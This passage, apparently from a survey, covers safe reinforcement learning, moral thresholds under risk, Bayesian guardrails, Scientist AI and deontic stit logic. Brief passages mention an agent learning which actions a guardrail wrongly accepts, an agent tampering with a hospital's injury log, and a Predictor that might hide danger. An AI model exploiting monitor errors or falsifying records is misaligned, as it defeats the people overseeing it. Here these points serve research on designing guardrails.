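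These percentages measure compliance on average. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, so a policy counted as safe may go far over the limit in some episodes. This is the right test for a limit on expected cost, but it would not establish compliance with a chance constraint or a CVaR limit, which the benchmark did not test.

An agent that satisfies the limit at the end of training may still have broken it along the way. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues measured how far costs exceeded the limit during training on the easiest versions of the tasks. P3O had the highest average overshoot on every task but one. While learning to make a humanoid robot run within a speed limit, it exceeded the cost limit of 25 by more than 25 on average. On that task, three of the four methods broke the limit during training, and all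 four satisfied it at the end. On two tasks that involve pushing a block and circling inside a boundary, all four broke it noticeably, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. These violations make such training unacceptable around people, though it is tolerable in a simulator.

When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 15, PPO-Lagrangian adapted, but its reward fell much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35. Giving the agents camera images instead of exact measurements made the limit harder to satisfy and reduced their rewards.

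Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits altogether where a violation would be catastrophic. They require that

P(c(s_t) > 0 at some time t) = 0

Costs are never negative, so this is equivalent to a limit of zero on the expected total cost. Existing algorithms can in principle handle such a limit, but they do so badly in practice. With a limit of zero, C − d is never negative, so the multiplier λ never decreases. If λ starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time. If λ becomes too high, it stays too high, and the agent may stop attempting the task.

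Wagner and colleagues' method first calculates the largest cut in expected cost that a small change of policy could achieve. It then requires a fixed share of that cut, usually 75%, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They compared it with ten other methods, all trained to a cost limit of zero. In one of the harder tasks, a simple robot had to reach goals among hazards. The new method completed 68% of episodes without a violation, compared with 47% for PPO-Lagrangian. The safest method, C-TRPO, reached 88%, but its average reward was negative. On two easier tasks with speed limits, the new method avoided violations in 98% to 100% of episodes.

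Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to causes that all the methods share. An agent learns little from rare violations, and estimates from a limited number of episodes are noisy. They recommend additional safeguards when a policy is in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering the agent's actions during training as well can greatly reduce or eliminate violations in training, while matching or exceeding the performance of constrained learning methods.

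### The argument against probability thresholds

Wagner and colleagues can require a probability of exactly zero because a simulator may contain a policy that achieves it. Outside a simulator, almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that this creates a problem for moral theories that forbid some kinds of action whatever the benefits. Such a theory forbids nearly everything if it rules out any action with a non-zero chance of being the prohibited kind, and almost nothing if it rules out only actions that are certain to be of that kind. The natural compromise is to forbid actions whose probability of being the prohibited kind exceeds some threshold, which amounts to a chance constraint.

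Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised an influential objection to this compromise. As Tarsney recounts it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory tells you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but never to kill someone who is a threat by accident. You do not know which kind of threat each skier is.

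Suppose that each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and that the threshold is 5%. Each shot on its own is within the limit, so the rule requires it. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

The threshold violates a principle that Huemer states: if each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. The condition "whether or not" excludes cases where the actions interact. In his example, cutting either of two wires alone defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off. A rule that checks each cut separately would miss the danger unless it calculated the risk of the second cut given the first. The skiers do not interact in this way, which is why the result seems paradoxical.

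The same problem arises with any fixed limit, including a limit on expected harm, because it can permit two actions separately but forbid the pair. Two actions like A in the table each have an expected harm of 1 and pass a limit of 1.2, but together they have an expected harm of 2 and exceed it. A penalty avoids this problem when the actions are independent, because if each action's reward is more than λ times its expected harm, their total reward is more than λ times their total expected harm. Huemer recommends a solution of this kind, in which a violation that is certain has some large but finite weight *W*, and a violation with probability *p* has the weight *pW*. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can then justify a violation that is certain.

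Defenders of thresholds have three main replies.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of actions, so that taking the first shot makes the second impermissible. Huemer objects, using the example of criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one-thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. If every conviction carried that risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would exceed 5% after about 1,026 convictions, and the courts would have to stop punishing anyone. Applying the threshold to each juror's own history would be just as odd, because jurors who had already served several times would need stronger evidence than new ones.

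Tarsney replies that a moral theory of this kind judges each choice separately, so the combined risk of two permitted choices is irrelevant. Jackson and Smith anticipate the difficulty that a good enough marksman could shoot both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney answers that this is still two choices, carried out with one movement. But if the only available shot is a single bullet through both skiers, there is only one choice, and its risk of 7.84% is too high. You may therefore shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive. For a software agent, the reply would also make compliance depend on how its designer divides a procedure into choices.

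The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, whom Tarsney counts among the threshold's defenders, give the third reply. They argue that the limit should protect individuals, so an action should be judged by the objections each person is entitled to make. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death, so neither has a complaint that would rule out shooting both. This view also fits the criminal courts, since a system can be certain to punish some innocent people while exposing each of them to only a small risk.

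Huemer rejects this reply with a counterexample. A soldier in a just war can end it, and save many more lives than he takes, in any of three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being civilians. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A rule that no individual may face a risk above 10% forbids only the first option, yet the expected numbers of innocent deaths are 0.101, 50 and 1,000,000. A limit on each person's risk is therefore inadequate by itself. It also doesn't solve the original problem when the same person faces repeated risks, as when a medical agent treats a patient every day.

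Tarsney also addresses the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. He counts one option as better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value, and more likely to reach some level. If you may have promised to help a friend this afternoon, helping her is better in this sense than going to a football match once the probability that you promised is at least 50%. But a judge should surely not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and Tarsney accepts that serious wrongs may require stricter rules. He also assumes in his simple argument that keeping a promise is infinitely valuable, as well as that breaking one is infinitely bad, but merely refraining from harm seldom seems infinitely valuable. Without the assumption of infinite value, the risky option always has some chance of the better result unless the violation is certain, so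 the 50% threshold no longer follows.

### Limits per action, per task and per lifetime

An AI agent may take far more actions than any person, so the unit to which a limit applies can matter more than the size of the limit. The table is for a hypothetical agent that carries out 10,000 tasks in its lifetime, with 100 actions in each, assuming that every action has the same independent risk and that the agent uses all of a 5% allowance.

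| The 5% limit applies to | Risk per action | Chance of harm in a task | Harmful tasks per lifetime, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1 in 20 | 99.4% | 9,941 |
| Each task | 1 in 1,950 | 5% | 500 |
| The whole lifetime | 1 in 19.5 million | 0.0005% | 0.05 |

A limit per action gives almost no protection over a long task. It can also miss harm that accumulates. If the rule counts only harms above 5, an agent that causes a harm of 3 twice never breaks it. A limit per task is better, but an operator can weaken it by dividing one job into several. A limit per lifetime controls the total but brings back the problem with the jurors. An agent that has used most of its allowance must refuse work that a new copy could accept, and an operator can restore the allowance by starting one.

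Expected harm is easier to manage across levels because the total expected harm is the sum of the expected harms of the individual tasks. If an operator wants at most 1 unit of expected harm from 1,000 tasks, it can allow each task 0.001. CVaR is almost as convenient, since the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

The Lagrange multiplier avoids the jurors' problem. An operator can set a limit on the expected harm of its whole fleet, find the multiplier λ at which the fleet meets that limit, and have every agent apply the same λ to the expected harm of every action. Each agent then uses the same standard regardless of its history, and splitting a job or starting a new copy doesn't change that standard. This limits only the fleet's expected total harm, so it could still allow action A, with its 1% chance of a harm of 100, and could still place most of the risk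 on one person. Preventing those results requires a separate limit on severe outcomes or on each person's risk, and the paradox of the two skiers applies again to that limit.

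## Limiting harm when the probabilities are unknown

The delivery robot in the previous section eventually drives at 40% of the people who block its doorway. At an estimated risk of one in ten, it would bump 4% of all the people who block the doorway, which is exactly the limit. If the true risk is three in ten, the robot bumps 12% under the same policy, while the calculation still gives 4%. A limit on estimated harm can therefore fail to limit actual harm when the model underestimates the risk.

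### Worst cases and regret

One remedy is to plan for a set of models instead of a single one. Suppose the robot's designer knows only that the chance of a bump lies between 0.05 and 0.3. To stay within the limit for every value in that range, the robot has to plan for 0.3. At each step it then drives on with probability 1/14 instead of 1/4, and waits 1.73 steps on average instead of 1.2.

A robust Markov decision process applies this idea to longer tasks. Each action *a* in each state *s* has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its reward under the worst of them:

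V(s) = max_a min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)]

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that this method requires approximate knowledge of every transition. An agent could get that knowledge only by exploring, which would require observing the failures the method is supposed to prevent.

Decision theorists study the same problem for single choices. Suppose a maintenance agent plans to restart a hospital server but is unsure whether the backup system works. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the backup working, in which case the chance that a restart harms a patient is 0.001. It assigns a probability of 0.05 to the backup being faulty, in which case the chance is 0.4. On average, the chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.021, so the restart is allowed under a limit of 0.05. But the backup either works or is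 faulty, so the true chance is either 0.001, which is far below the limit, or 0.4, which is eight times the limit.

Suppose that a restart has a value of 10 and harm to a patient has a value of −100. With an engineer standing by, the value of the restart drops to 6, but the chance of harm falls to 0 if the backup works and 0.1 if it is faulty. An action's regret under a theory is how much worse it does than the best action under that theory.

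| Action | Backup works | Backup faulty | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart now | 9.9 | −30 | 7.9 | −30 | 30 |
| Restart with an engineer | 6 | −4 | 5.5 | −4 | 4 |
| Leave the server alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

An agent that maximises the average restarts the server now. One that follows the maxmin rule, which selects the action with the best worst case, leaves the server alone. One that minimises its largest regret calls the engineer.

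Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the maxmin rule its standard justification in 1989. They proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms, including a preference for hedging when probabilities are unclear, acts as if she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. The axioms do not determine which distributions belong in the set. Once a distribution is included, its plausibility does not matter, just as an outcome's probability does not matter under a worst-case limit.

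Minimax regret is less extreme, but the action it selects can depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, a fourth action could be worth −50 if the backup works and 10 if it is faulty. This action has the largest regret, 59.9, but adding it raises the regret of the engineer option to 14 and that of leaving the server alone to only 10, so the agent now leaves the server alone.

### A bound from the plausible theories

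Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a rule between averaging risk estimates and assuming the worst case. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that expert, so the committee acts on the highest risk estimate that any member gives, which is at least as high as the correct one. It should ignore estimates from members whose theories fit the evidence badly, because they are less credible.

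A theory's posterior, its probability given the data, measures its credibility. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the theory's prior probability times the probability the theory assigns to the data. Harm is a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the theory. Designers can use any of the earlier definitions of harm, but to account for severity they must define the event as harm above some amount.

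The first result applies to independent data, meaning observations that all come from one fixed distribution and do not influence each other. For a proposed action *x* and data *D*, the guardrail finds the theory τ with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. For the restart, the product is 0.00095 if the backup works and 0.02 if it is faulty. The estimate is therefore 0.4, and the guardrail blocks the restart.

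Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior, and from then on another theory can have a larger product only by assigning harm a higher probability. However, the theorem does not give the amount of data required, so a user cannot tell whether the bound holds yet. For example, if the chance of harm with a working backup were 0.03 instead of 0.001, the theory that the backup works would have the larger product, 0.0285. The guardrail would then allow the restart, even if the backup were faulty and the true risk were 0.4.

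Independent data are also unrealistic for an agent, because what it observes depends on what it has done. For the general case, the paper ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory only if

P(theory | D) ≥ α × (total posterior of this theory and all more probable ones)

The guardrail then estimates the probability of harm as the highest value under any theory with a posterior of at least α. With α = 0.01, it keeps both theories about the backup, so the estimate is 0.4 and it blocks the restart. With α = 0.1, it keeps only the theory that the backup works, so it allows the restart.

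The guarantee now covers every action at every time. The chance that the estimate ever falls below the true probability of harm is at most α divided by the true theory's prior. Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of the prior is at most δ. If the prior is 0.5, the chance that the posterior ever falls below 0.01 is at most 2%, so the guardrail with α = 0.01 is reliable with probability at least 98%. If the prior is 0.05, this lower bound falls to 80%, and if the prior is 0.01 or less, there is no guarantee.

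The paper also uses the product rule to derive a bound for dependent data, but this bound is often too loose to be useful. For example, with a prior of 0.5 and 98% confidence, we divide the largest product, 0.02, by 0.02 × 0.5. This gives an upper limit of 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

Theories can also differ over what counts as harm. Suppose harm is an injury to a patient under one theory and an injury recorded in the hospital's log under another. While the log is accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so with a small enough α the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the log is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence for the theory that only recorded injuries matter.

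### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten levers has a visible code of ten zeros and ones. A lever's average reward is the number of places where its code and a hidden code of the same length both have a 1. The agent starts by treating the 1,024 possible hidden codes as equally likely theories. The machine explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a threshold set near the average reward of a typical best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous.

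The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each guardrail, which blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit *C*.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm (for comparison only) | almost no deaths at low *C*, many at *C* = 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | no deaths at low *C*, frequent deaths and usually less reward than the first guardrail at higher *C* |
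| Highest plausible estimate, α near 1 | few actions blocked, frequent deaths |
| Highest plausible estimate, α near 0 | almost every action blocked, few deaths, little reward |
| Product rule for independent data | about as cautious as α near 0 |

With intermediate values of α, the highest plausible estimate performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. This experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule, although the average is unusually trustworthy here because the 1,024 theories cover every possibility. The deaths at *C* = 0.1 under the true probabilities again result from limiting the risk of each action separately, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

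The formal guarantee does little to explain these results. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee gives a meaningful bound only when α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk far more often than guaranteed, mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe levers. When a lever had a true risk of 0.5 and α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated that risk.

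### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter build caution into the agent, whereas a guardrail only vetoes actions that something else proposes. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across the kept models is highest. In the hospital example, an agent with β = 0.9 keeps only the model in which the backup works, while one with β = 0.99 also keeps the model in which it fails.

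Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under them. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

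Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the agent's chance of asking for help approaches zero. In one of their examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time instead of simply imitating the mentor.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that nobody has thought to define. For each such event, imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Since the event has not occurred, the twin fits all the data exactly as well as the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among its models, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does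 something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where *w* is the twin's prior probability. If *w* is 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a higher probability on the true world. If the true world began at 0.01 and rose almost to 1, the twin would rise with it to about 1 in 1,000, and β = 0.99999 would be enough.

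The theorem applies to beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would neither cure nor cause a disease for the first time unless the mentor had done so first. It does not cover kinds of harm that have already occurred, such as traffic injuries. It also does not rule out the mentor causing a catastrophe while choosing on the agent's behalf.

A later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero. Cohen and Hutter avoid this dilemma by assuming instead that the agent's candidate models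 include both the real world and the mentor's actual policy.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A mentor with a 99.99% chance per step has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, while an agent with a 99.9% chance per step has only a 37% chance. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average shortfall per step shrink to zero, but this measure sets the much stricter requirement that the total shortfall shrink to zero.

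### If the true theory is missing

All the Bayesian guarantees above assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior. If the server also controls the ventilators and neither theory includes that connection, no value of α produces a valid bound.

More data may not reveal that the agent has left out the true theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two equal and opposite biases. Suppose these are a 70% and a 30% chance of heads. Ten more heads than tails makes the 70% theory about 4,800 times as probable as the 30% theory, and ten more tails than heads does the opposite. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the agent favours one of these wrong theories at least this strongly. However long the tosses continue, it keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

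*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an anonymous draft, argues that the assumption is circular, because checking that the candidates include a theory that is correct about everything relevant to harm requires already knowing that the system understands the world well enough to be safe. The draft also claims that the guarantee has no approximate version if the assumption fails. This is slightly too strong, since Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict past observations almost perfectly and still be wrong about an untried action, so the objection still applies to untried actions, where it matters most.

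One reply is to consider far more theories. Cohen and Hutter's framework allows a set that includes essentially every world a computer could simulate, so the set very likely contains the true world. However, nobody can compute the posterior over such a set. Cohen and Hutter accept this and offer their agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### If one alarming theory blocks everything

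A large set of theories also makes it more likely that one of them will block a harmless action. Further evidence sometimes solves this. Suppose a working backup always passes a self-test, while a faulty one passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of a fault. After three passes, the probability of a fault is 0.0065, below the α of 0.01, and the guardrail allows the restart. The product rule needs five passes to allow it.

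If the server has no self-test, the chance of a fault stays at 5% and the guardrail blocks the restart indefinitely. Evidence cannot rule out some theories. For example, "restarts are safe until tomorrow and deadly afterwards" fits every past observation. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems.

A designer can raise α, but this weakens the guarantee. With a prior of 0.5 on the true theory, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the guaranteed reliability from 98% to 80%. A prior that favours simple theories gives less weight to elaborate theories of harm, including any that are true. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This is probably the best option where someone competent is available, since a person can inspect the backup when the agent cannot. But designers cannot simply stop unlikely theories from blocking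 actions, because Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the imaginary twin world, which is usually false, to prevent the catastrophe.

### Approximating the posterior

For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior and using a similar method to search for cautious theories. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. Until they do, the estimates contain errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn which ones the guardrail wrongly accepts.

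This programme has become part of the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as keeping a posterior over theories, favouring simpler ones that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for its central component, the Predictor. Developers would first rewrite the training text to separate facts from claims, so that "the backup works" becomes "the manual states that the backup works". They would then train the Predictor to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, and never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

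The Predictor would also serve as a guardrail. It would block an action if the log-odds of harm from acting exceeded the log-odds of harm from abstaining, the default action, by more than a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) If leaving the server alone carries a risk of 0.001, a restart with a risk of 0.021 raises the log-odds by 3.1. An action that raises a risk from 0.40 to 0.45 raises the log-odds by only 0.2, although it increases the probability of harm by 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the restart.

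The paper's theorem addresses the fear that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards those errors, though the limit on *C* remains an assumption.

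Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define danger relative to the posterior rather than the real world, and their definition excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The posterior probability of harm is an average over theories, so a perfect Predictor would give the restart a 0.021 probability of harm even if the backup were faulty and the real risk were 0.4. To block the restart at a limit of 0.05, a designer would still have to add a cautious rule like the one from 2024.

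*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the further objection that a Scientist AI cannot reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. If the Scientist AI were equally capable, the paper argues, there would be little reason to use the untrusted system. The 2026 safety case leaves adversarial queries to future work. LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, says it expects the system to provide guardrails for AI agents.

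## Logics of agency and the obligation to avoid harm

A guardrail can block a dangerous action, but it does not specify what the agent ought to do instead, or whether the agent is at fault if someone is harmed anyway. To reason about these questions, a program needs a logic that can express obligations as statements.

A description of behaviour cannot express an obligation. If a robot drives past a person in silence, the description "the robot warns the person before driving past" is false, but the duty "the robot ought to warn the person" is still true, which is why the silence counts as a violation. Descriptions of outcomes also leave out who did what and what else they could have done. "The person receives a warning" is true if a passing nurse shouts, and a year of logs without an injury could come from a careful robot or a reckless one that was lucky.

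Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and other philosophers developed stit logic in the late twentieth century to describe agents and their options. Later researchers added obligations to it.

### Moments, histories and choices

*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) sets out the standard model, a tree of moments that branches only towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one possible course of events. At each moment, every agent has several choices, and each choice is the set of histories that remain possible if the agent makes it. An agent therefore narrows down the future by acting, but usually does not fix it, because other agents act too.

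Suppose a robot on a hospital ward holds a bottle of a drug that would poison the patient. It can inject the drug, leave the bottle on the bedside table or lock it away. The patient will either drink whatever is within reach or drink nothing. This gives six histories:

| Robot's choice | Patient drinks | Patient does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Inject the drug | harm | harm |
| Leave the bottle out | harm | no harm |
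| Lock the bottle away | no harm | no harm |

Each row is one of the robot's choices, and each column is one of the patient's. Stit logic describes such a table with the following operators:

- □φ: φ is settled, meaning that it holds in every history that passes through the present moment.
- ◇φ: φ is possible, meaning that it holds in at least one of those histories.
- [α]φ: agent α sees to it that φ, meaning that φ holds in every history in the choice α makes. This is the Chellas version, after the philosopher Brian Chellas.
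- [α]φ ∧ ¬□φ: the deliberative version, which adds that φ was not already settled.

The extra condition matters when harm is inevitable. If a patient will die tonight whatever anyone does, the Chellas version implies that everyone in the hospital, including the cleaner, sees to it that he dies, while the deliberative version implies that nobody does. A rule against seeing to a patient's death would therefore be impossible to obey on the Chellas version.

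The model must also satisfy two conditions. First, every combination of the agents' choices at a moment must be possible, so one agent cannot remove another's options by acting at the same time. Second, an agent cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. A robot that leaves the bottle out and plans to lock it away in an hour has therefore not yet seen to it that the patient is safe, since it could still do otherwise.

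### Causing, allowing and failing to prevent

With these operators, we can separate three claims about the robot.

| Claim | Formula | True when the robot |
|---|---|---|
| It causes harm | [robot]harm ∧ ¬□harm | injects the drug |
| It allows harm | ¬[robot]¬harm ∧ ◇[robot]¬harm | injects the drug or leaves the bottle out |
| It fails to prevent harm | harm ∧ ◇[robot]¬harm | injects the drug, or leaves the bottle out and the patient drinks |

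Allowing harm here means leaving it possible when another choice would have ruled it out. If the patient happens not to drink, the robot has still allowed harm but has not failed to prevent any. Ramírez Abarca calls responsibility for a contribution active and responsibility for an omission passive, and Asimov's rule for robots covers both.

Under this definition, neither the robot that leaves the bottle out nor the patient who drinks from it causes the harm. Only their two choices together guarantee the poisoning, since the patient could have chosen not to drink and the robot could have locked the bottle away. This holds even if 99 patients in 100 would drink, because "sees to it that" requires certainty. The but-for test, by contrast, counts the robot's choice as a cause, because locking the bottle away would have saved the patient. A designer who translates "do not cause harm" into stit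 logic therefore gets a very weak rule, and should probably forbid allowing harm as well.

Some researchers assign each agent a share of responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and a crash happens only if neither car stops.

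If the second car had braked, the first car's failure to brake would have raised the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. Since the second car did not brake, the first car's failure to brake raised the chance from 0.2 to 1. The first car's share is the average of these two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash if both cars had braked.

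The first car has the larger share because it had better brakes. This is reasonable after a crash, but it could give a manufacturer a bad incentive. If the first car's brakes were as poor as the second's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, unless the model also included the manufacturer's earlier choice of brakes.

### From the best outcome to the best choice

We can add obligations by giving each history a value. Under the simplest rule, φ ought to be the case if φ holds in all the best histories. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 10* apply this rule to an athlete called Albert. When he does his best, the result is worth 8 if he wins a medal and at least 5 if he does not. When he makes less effort, it is worth 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins in the best history. But he has no obligation to see to it that he wins, because nothing he does can guarantee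 a medal. He ought only to see to it that he does his best.

This seems right for Albert, but the rule fails when the best outcome requires a gamble. John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* made this problem central. In the version given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, you can keep your $5 or bet it on a coin toss and end up with either $10 or nothing. You bet in the best history, so the rule implies that you ought to bet. Most people would say that you have no such duty. The rule would give the same answer if the chance of winning were one in a million, because it considers only the best history.

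Horty's solution is to compare choices instead of single histories. Choice *L′* is at least as good as choice *L* if, whatever the other agents do, every history in *L′* is worth at least as much as every history in *L*. If the reverse is not also true, *L′* dominates *L*. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. Then

α ought to see to it that φ if φ holds in every history of every optimal choice.

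In the gamble, $10 is more than $5 and $0 is less, so neither choice dominates the other. Both are optimal, so there is no duty to bet and no duty to refrain.

That answer is sensible for $5, but the same reasoning weakens duties to avoid harm. Suppose that any poisoning on the ward has a value of −10. Locking the bottle away is worth 1 whether or not the patient drinks. Leaving it out is worth 2 if she does not drink, because it saves a nurse a trip.

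Leaving the bottle out is better if she doesn't drink and worse if she does, so neither choice dominates the other. The robot therefore has no duty to lock the bottle away, although it does have a duty not to inject the drug. Changing −10 to −1,000,000 would make no difference, because dominance depends only on the order of the values. Saving a trip is enough to cancel the duty to prevent a death, because if leaving the bottle out saved no trip and was also worth 1 when she doesn't drink, locking it away would dominate and become a duty.

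The obvious remedy is to include probabilities. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a belief-based ought, under which an agent ought to bring about whatever follows from all the choices with the highest expected value, given its beliefs. If value is measured in money, betting has an expected value of 10*p*, where *p* is the probability the agent assigns to winning, and keeping the money has a value of 5. The agent therefore ought to bet if *p* is above 0.5 and keep the money if *p* is below 0.5. With a fair coin, the two choices tie and the agent has no duty to make either one.

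The severity of harm now matters too. Leaving the bottle out has a higher expected value than locking it away only if the chance that the patient drinks is below 1 in 12. If a poisoning had a value of −1,000,000, that chance would have to be below about one in a million. But under the belief-based ought, an agent is rarely free to choose. For example, at odds of 50.1%, keeping your $5 already violates a duty.

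### What the agent knows

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take their main example from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is safe if the patient's stomach is empty but deadly if he has eaten recently. His chart wrongly shows that he has not eaten. The anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies.

They set the value of a successful anaesthetic at 1, of withholding it at 0 and of the patient's death at −1. The anaesthetist is 90% confident that his stomach is empty. What she ought to do depends on which kind of ought we mean:

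| Kind of ought | Basis | If he has not eaten | If he has eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | dominance, given the facts | give the drug | withhold it |
| Subjective | dominance in every situation she cannot rule out | no duty | no duty |
| Belief-based | expected value | give the drug | give the drug |

Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it. So the anaesthetist violated her objective duty but fulfilled her belief-based one, which is a good reason to excuse her. Following Broersen, Ramírez Abarca distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about, informationally responsible if they also did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if they also intended it. The anaesthetist is only causally responsible for the death.

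An agent can also have an objective duty that it has no way of knowingly fulfilling. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, point out that knowing that some password opens a safe is different from knowing which one does. Suppose the safe contains an antidote that a patient needs, and the robot has time to try only one of three equally likely passwords. One of its choices would save the patient, so under the objective ought it has a duty to save her, but it will probably fail through no fault of its own.

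The belief-based ought avoids this result. An agent ought to see to it that φ in this sense only if it has a choice that it knows would bring about φ. Trying any of the three passwords has the same expected value, and the robot knows only that each of these choices involves trying a password. It therefore has a duty to try a password, but no duty to save the patient.

### Ought implies can when every choice is risky

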